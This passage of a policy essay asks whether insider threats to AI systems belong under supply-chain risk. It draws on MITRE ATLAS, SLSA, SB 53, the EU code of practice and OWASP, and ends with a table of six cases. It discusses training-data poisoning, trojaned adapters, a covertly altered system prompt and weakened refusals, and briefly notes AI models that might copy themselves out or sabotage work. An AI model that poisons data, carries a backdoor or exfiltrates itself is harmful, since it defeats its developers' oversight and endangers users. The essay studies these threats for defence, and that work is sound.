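MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE lists training-data poisoning as one technique and explains that the poisoned data may enter through a compromised supply chain or after the attacker gains access to the system. The engineer in the example already has access. Another technique, the abuse of valid accounts, fits an employee using their own token less well than a thief using a stolen one. A defender who follows ATLAS from the first step will look for signs of reconnaissance and a break-in, but an insider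 may leave neither.

A supply-chain framework can explicitly cover insiders, at least in the broad sense of the term. SLSA is the most direct example. Its threat model follows software from source code to distribution, and the threats to the source include an authorised person making an unauthorised change, which is classified as an insider threat.

SLSA also lists three threats that its version 1.0, published in 2023, left unaddressed: two trusted people who collude to write and approve a bad change, a reviewer who is tricked, and a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. That version treated agreement between two trusted people as a substitute for what the software's producer intended. The rule is workable for deciding whether a change is official, but it also treats sabotage by two colluding colleagues as the company's own decision.

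### What the law covers

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, covers tampering and theft by insiders and outsiders in the same provision. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The clause protects only weights, so it does not cover a changed system prompt, or poisoned data that no training run has used yet. The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply to tuning. A tuning engineer has permission to change the weights, so a lawyer could argue that even a run on secretly poisoned data was authorised. SLSA's distinction between an authorised person and an unauthorised change suggests a good answer, because nobody gave permission to poison the data. But the clause would probably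 not apply to a careless engineer who gets a bad result from tuning on an approved dataset, because that change was authorised.

The law requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but unauthorised changes to weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it as an unauthorised change. The framework requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does not cover a hospital that tunes a downloaded model.

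The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly covers insiders. Under its chapter on safety and security, companies that sign agree to specify the threat actors their security should withstand, which must include insiders. An appendix lists measures against insider threats under a separate heading, including background checks on staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The heading also covers AI models that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

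This is the closest either text comes to covering the insiders who tune models, but signing the code is voluntary. The security commitment is mainly about unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so a company could satisfy much of it while paying little attention to integrity. xAI signed the chapter in the summer of 2025, within three months of the May edit to Grok's prompt. That edit did not change the weights, so most of the chapter's security measures would not have prevented it.

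### Three ways to classify an insider

There is a practical case for classifying insider threats under the supply chain. Provenance records, isolated build services and comparisons between versions of a dataset work the same way whether a colleague or a supplier poisoned the data, so a team that installs them to check suppliers also gains some protection against colleagues. An investigator who finds a bad adapter usually does not know who made it, and the accounts in the logs may belong to honest people, as the second attack on LiteLLM showed. Using one category for both threats lets the team start by examining the file, before it knows who was responsible.

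Classing insiders as a supply-chain risk can lead teams to overlook them. The term covers staff only in its broad sense, and a team that follows OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry will mostly examine other firms. A typical supply-chain check also passes any unchanged file from an approved source, even when that source is an insider.

People who want a separate category for insiders can argue that checks of origin fail when a trusted person has approved the change, and that the remaining controls rarely appear on a supplier checklist. These controls include dividing duties, assigning reviewers at random, removing access when people change jobs, and giving coerced employees someone safe to tell. Different departments also run them, since a procurement office that vets suppliers shouldn't be investigating colleagues. A named category also makes gaps easier to see. For example, readers could criticise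 Anthropic for excluding sophisticated insiders from its 2025 security standard because the company had named them as a group.

An insider category fits badly into a list of acts because it is defined by who caused the incident, so one incident can belong in two categories. Suppose 30 incidents in a database involve poisoned data, and insiders caused 12 of them. If each incident must have a single label, moving those 12 to a new insider category reduces the poisoning count from 30 to 18. Poisoning could then fall several places in a ranking even though it was just as common as before.

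A category for malicious insiders is also hard to apply, because the team must establish intent before it can file a case, and that may take years. Tian says he wanted computing power for other researchers, and xAI has never named the person who changed Grok's prompt.

Treating "insider" as a property of the attacker avoids the double counting. For each incident, the team records what somebody changed, what access the person had, and whether they intended harm. With five objects (data, labels, code, weights and prompts), three kinds of access (staff, supplier's staff and outsider) and two kinds of intent, there are

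5 × 3 × 2 = 30

combinations. A top-ten list has no room for 30 entries, but an incident form with three fields can record all of them. The 12 cases in the example would then count both as poisoning and as insider incidents. Stolen credentials need one more field, for whose account the person used, because the thief is an outsider with an employee's permissions.

The objection to this approach is that people may ignore a property that applies to every entry when no department is responsible for it. OWASP's entry on poisoning supports this objection, because its definition already allowed for insiders in 2025 but none of its ten recommendations mentioned them.

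### Six cases

The table applies the categories to six cases. For each case except the adapter, the last column lists a control that a team could miss if it only vetted suppliers and checked where files came from. For the adapter, it lists a control that a team could miss if it only watched its own staff.

| Case | Supply chain, narrow sense | Supply chain, broad sense | Separate insider category | Control that the team could miss |
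|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's intern interferes with training jobs | No | Yes, as part of the training process | Yes | Permissions that stop one person from altering or ending a colleague's job |
| Somebody changes Grok's prompt in May 2025 | No | Yes, as the final configuration | Yes, if an employee did it | A second approval that the release system enforces |
| A rater on the payroll gives false ratings | No | Yes, as labelling | Yes | Comparing raters' agreement by topic |
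| A contractor's employee writes harmful examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, under CISA's definition | A record of who wrote each example, and checks by people outside the firm |
| An engineer downloads a trojaned adapter | Yes | Yes | No, if the engineer followed the rules | Testing the adapter on the company's own model |
| A team weakens refusals through careless tuning | No, if it used its own data | Yes, as tuning | Only if the category includes mistakes | The same refusal test before and after tuning |

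The narrow sense covers only two of the six cases. The broad sense covers all six, but each needs a different control, so a team that knows only that an incident is a "supply-chain problem" knows very little about what to do. A separate insider category covers up to five. If it required malice, only the rater and the contractor's employee would be certain to qualify, assuming both lied on purpose.

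The contractor's employee fits every category but could still be overlooked, because the procurement office may assume that the security team watches individuals, while the security team assumes that procurement has vetted the firm. Deciding which of them checks the tuning examples would help more than agreeing on how to classify the employee.

Dong and colleagues studied an outsider who publishes a trojaned adapter. If an engineer at the victim's company installed it without running a required test, a careless insider contributed too. The team can record both people on a form with separate fields, but must leave one out if it has to choose a single category.

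These cases support sorting incidents by what was changed and recording the person's access and intent alongside. OWASP could add two scenarios to each relevant entry, one in which the attacker has approved access and one in which nobody intends harm, so that teams don't overlook insiders. The entries on supply chain and poisoning would need only a few more sentences. Unauthorised changes to system prompts need more work because the list has no clear place for them, whether an insider or an outsider makes them.

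A large developer also has good reason to run a separate insider programme, because someone must be responsible for dividing duties, removing old permissions and hearing reports from employees under pressure. That programme does not require a separate entry in a public list of risks. A hospital that rents the finished model cannot run such a programme for its supplier, but before signing a contract it can ask who at the developer can change the model without a second person's approval.
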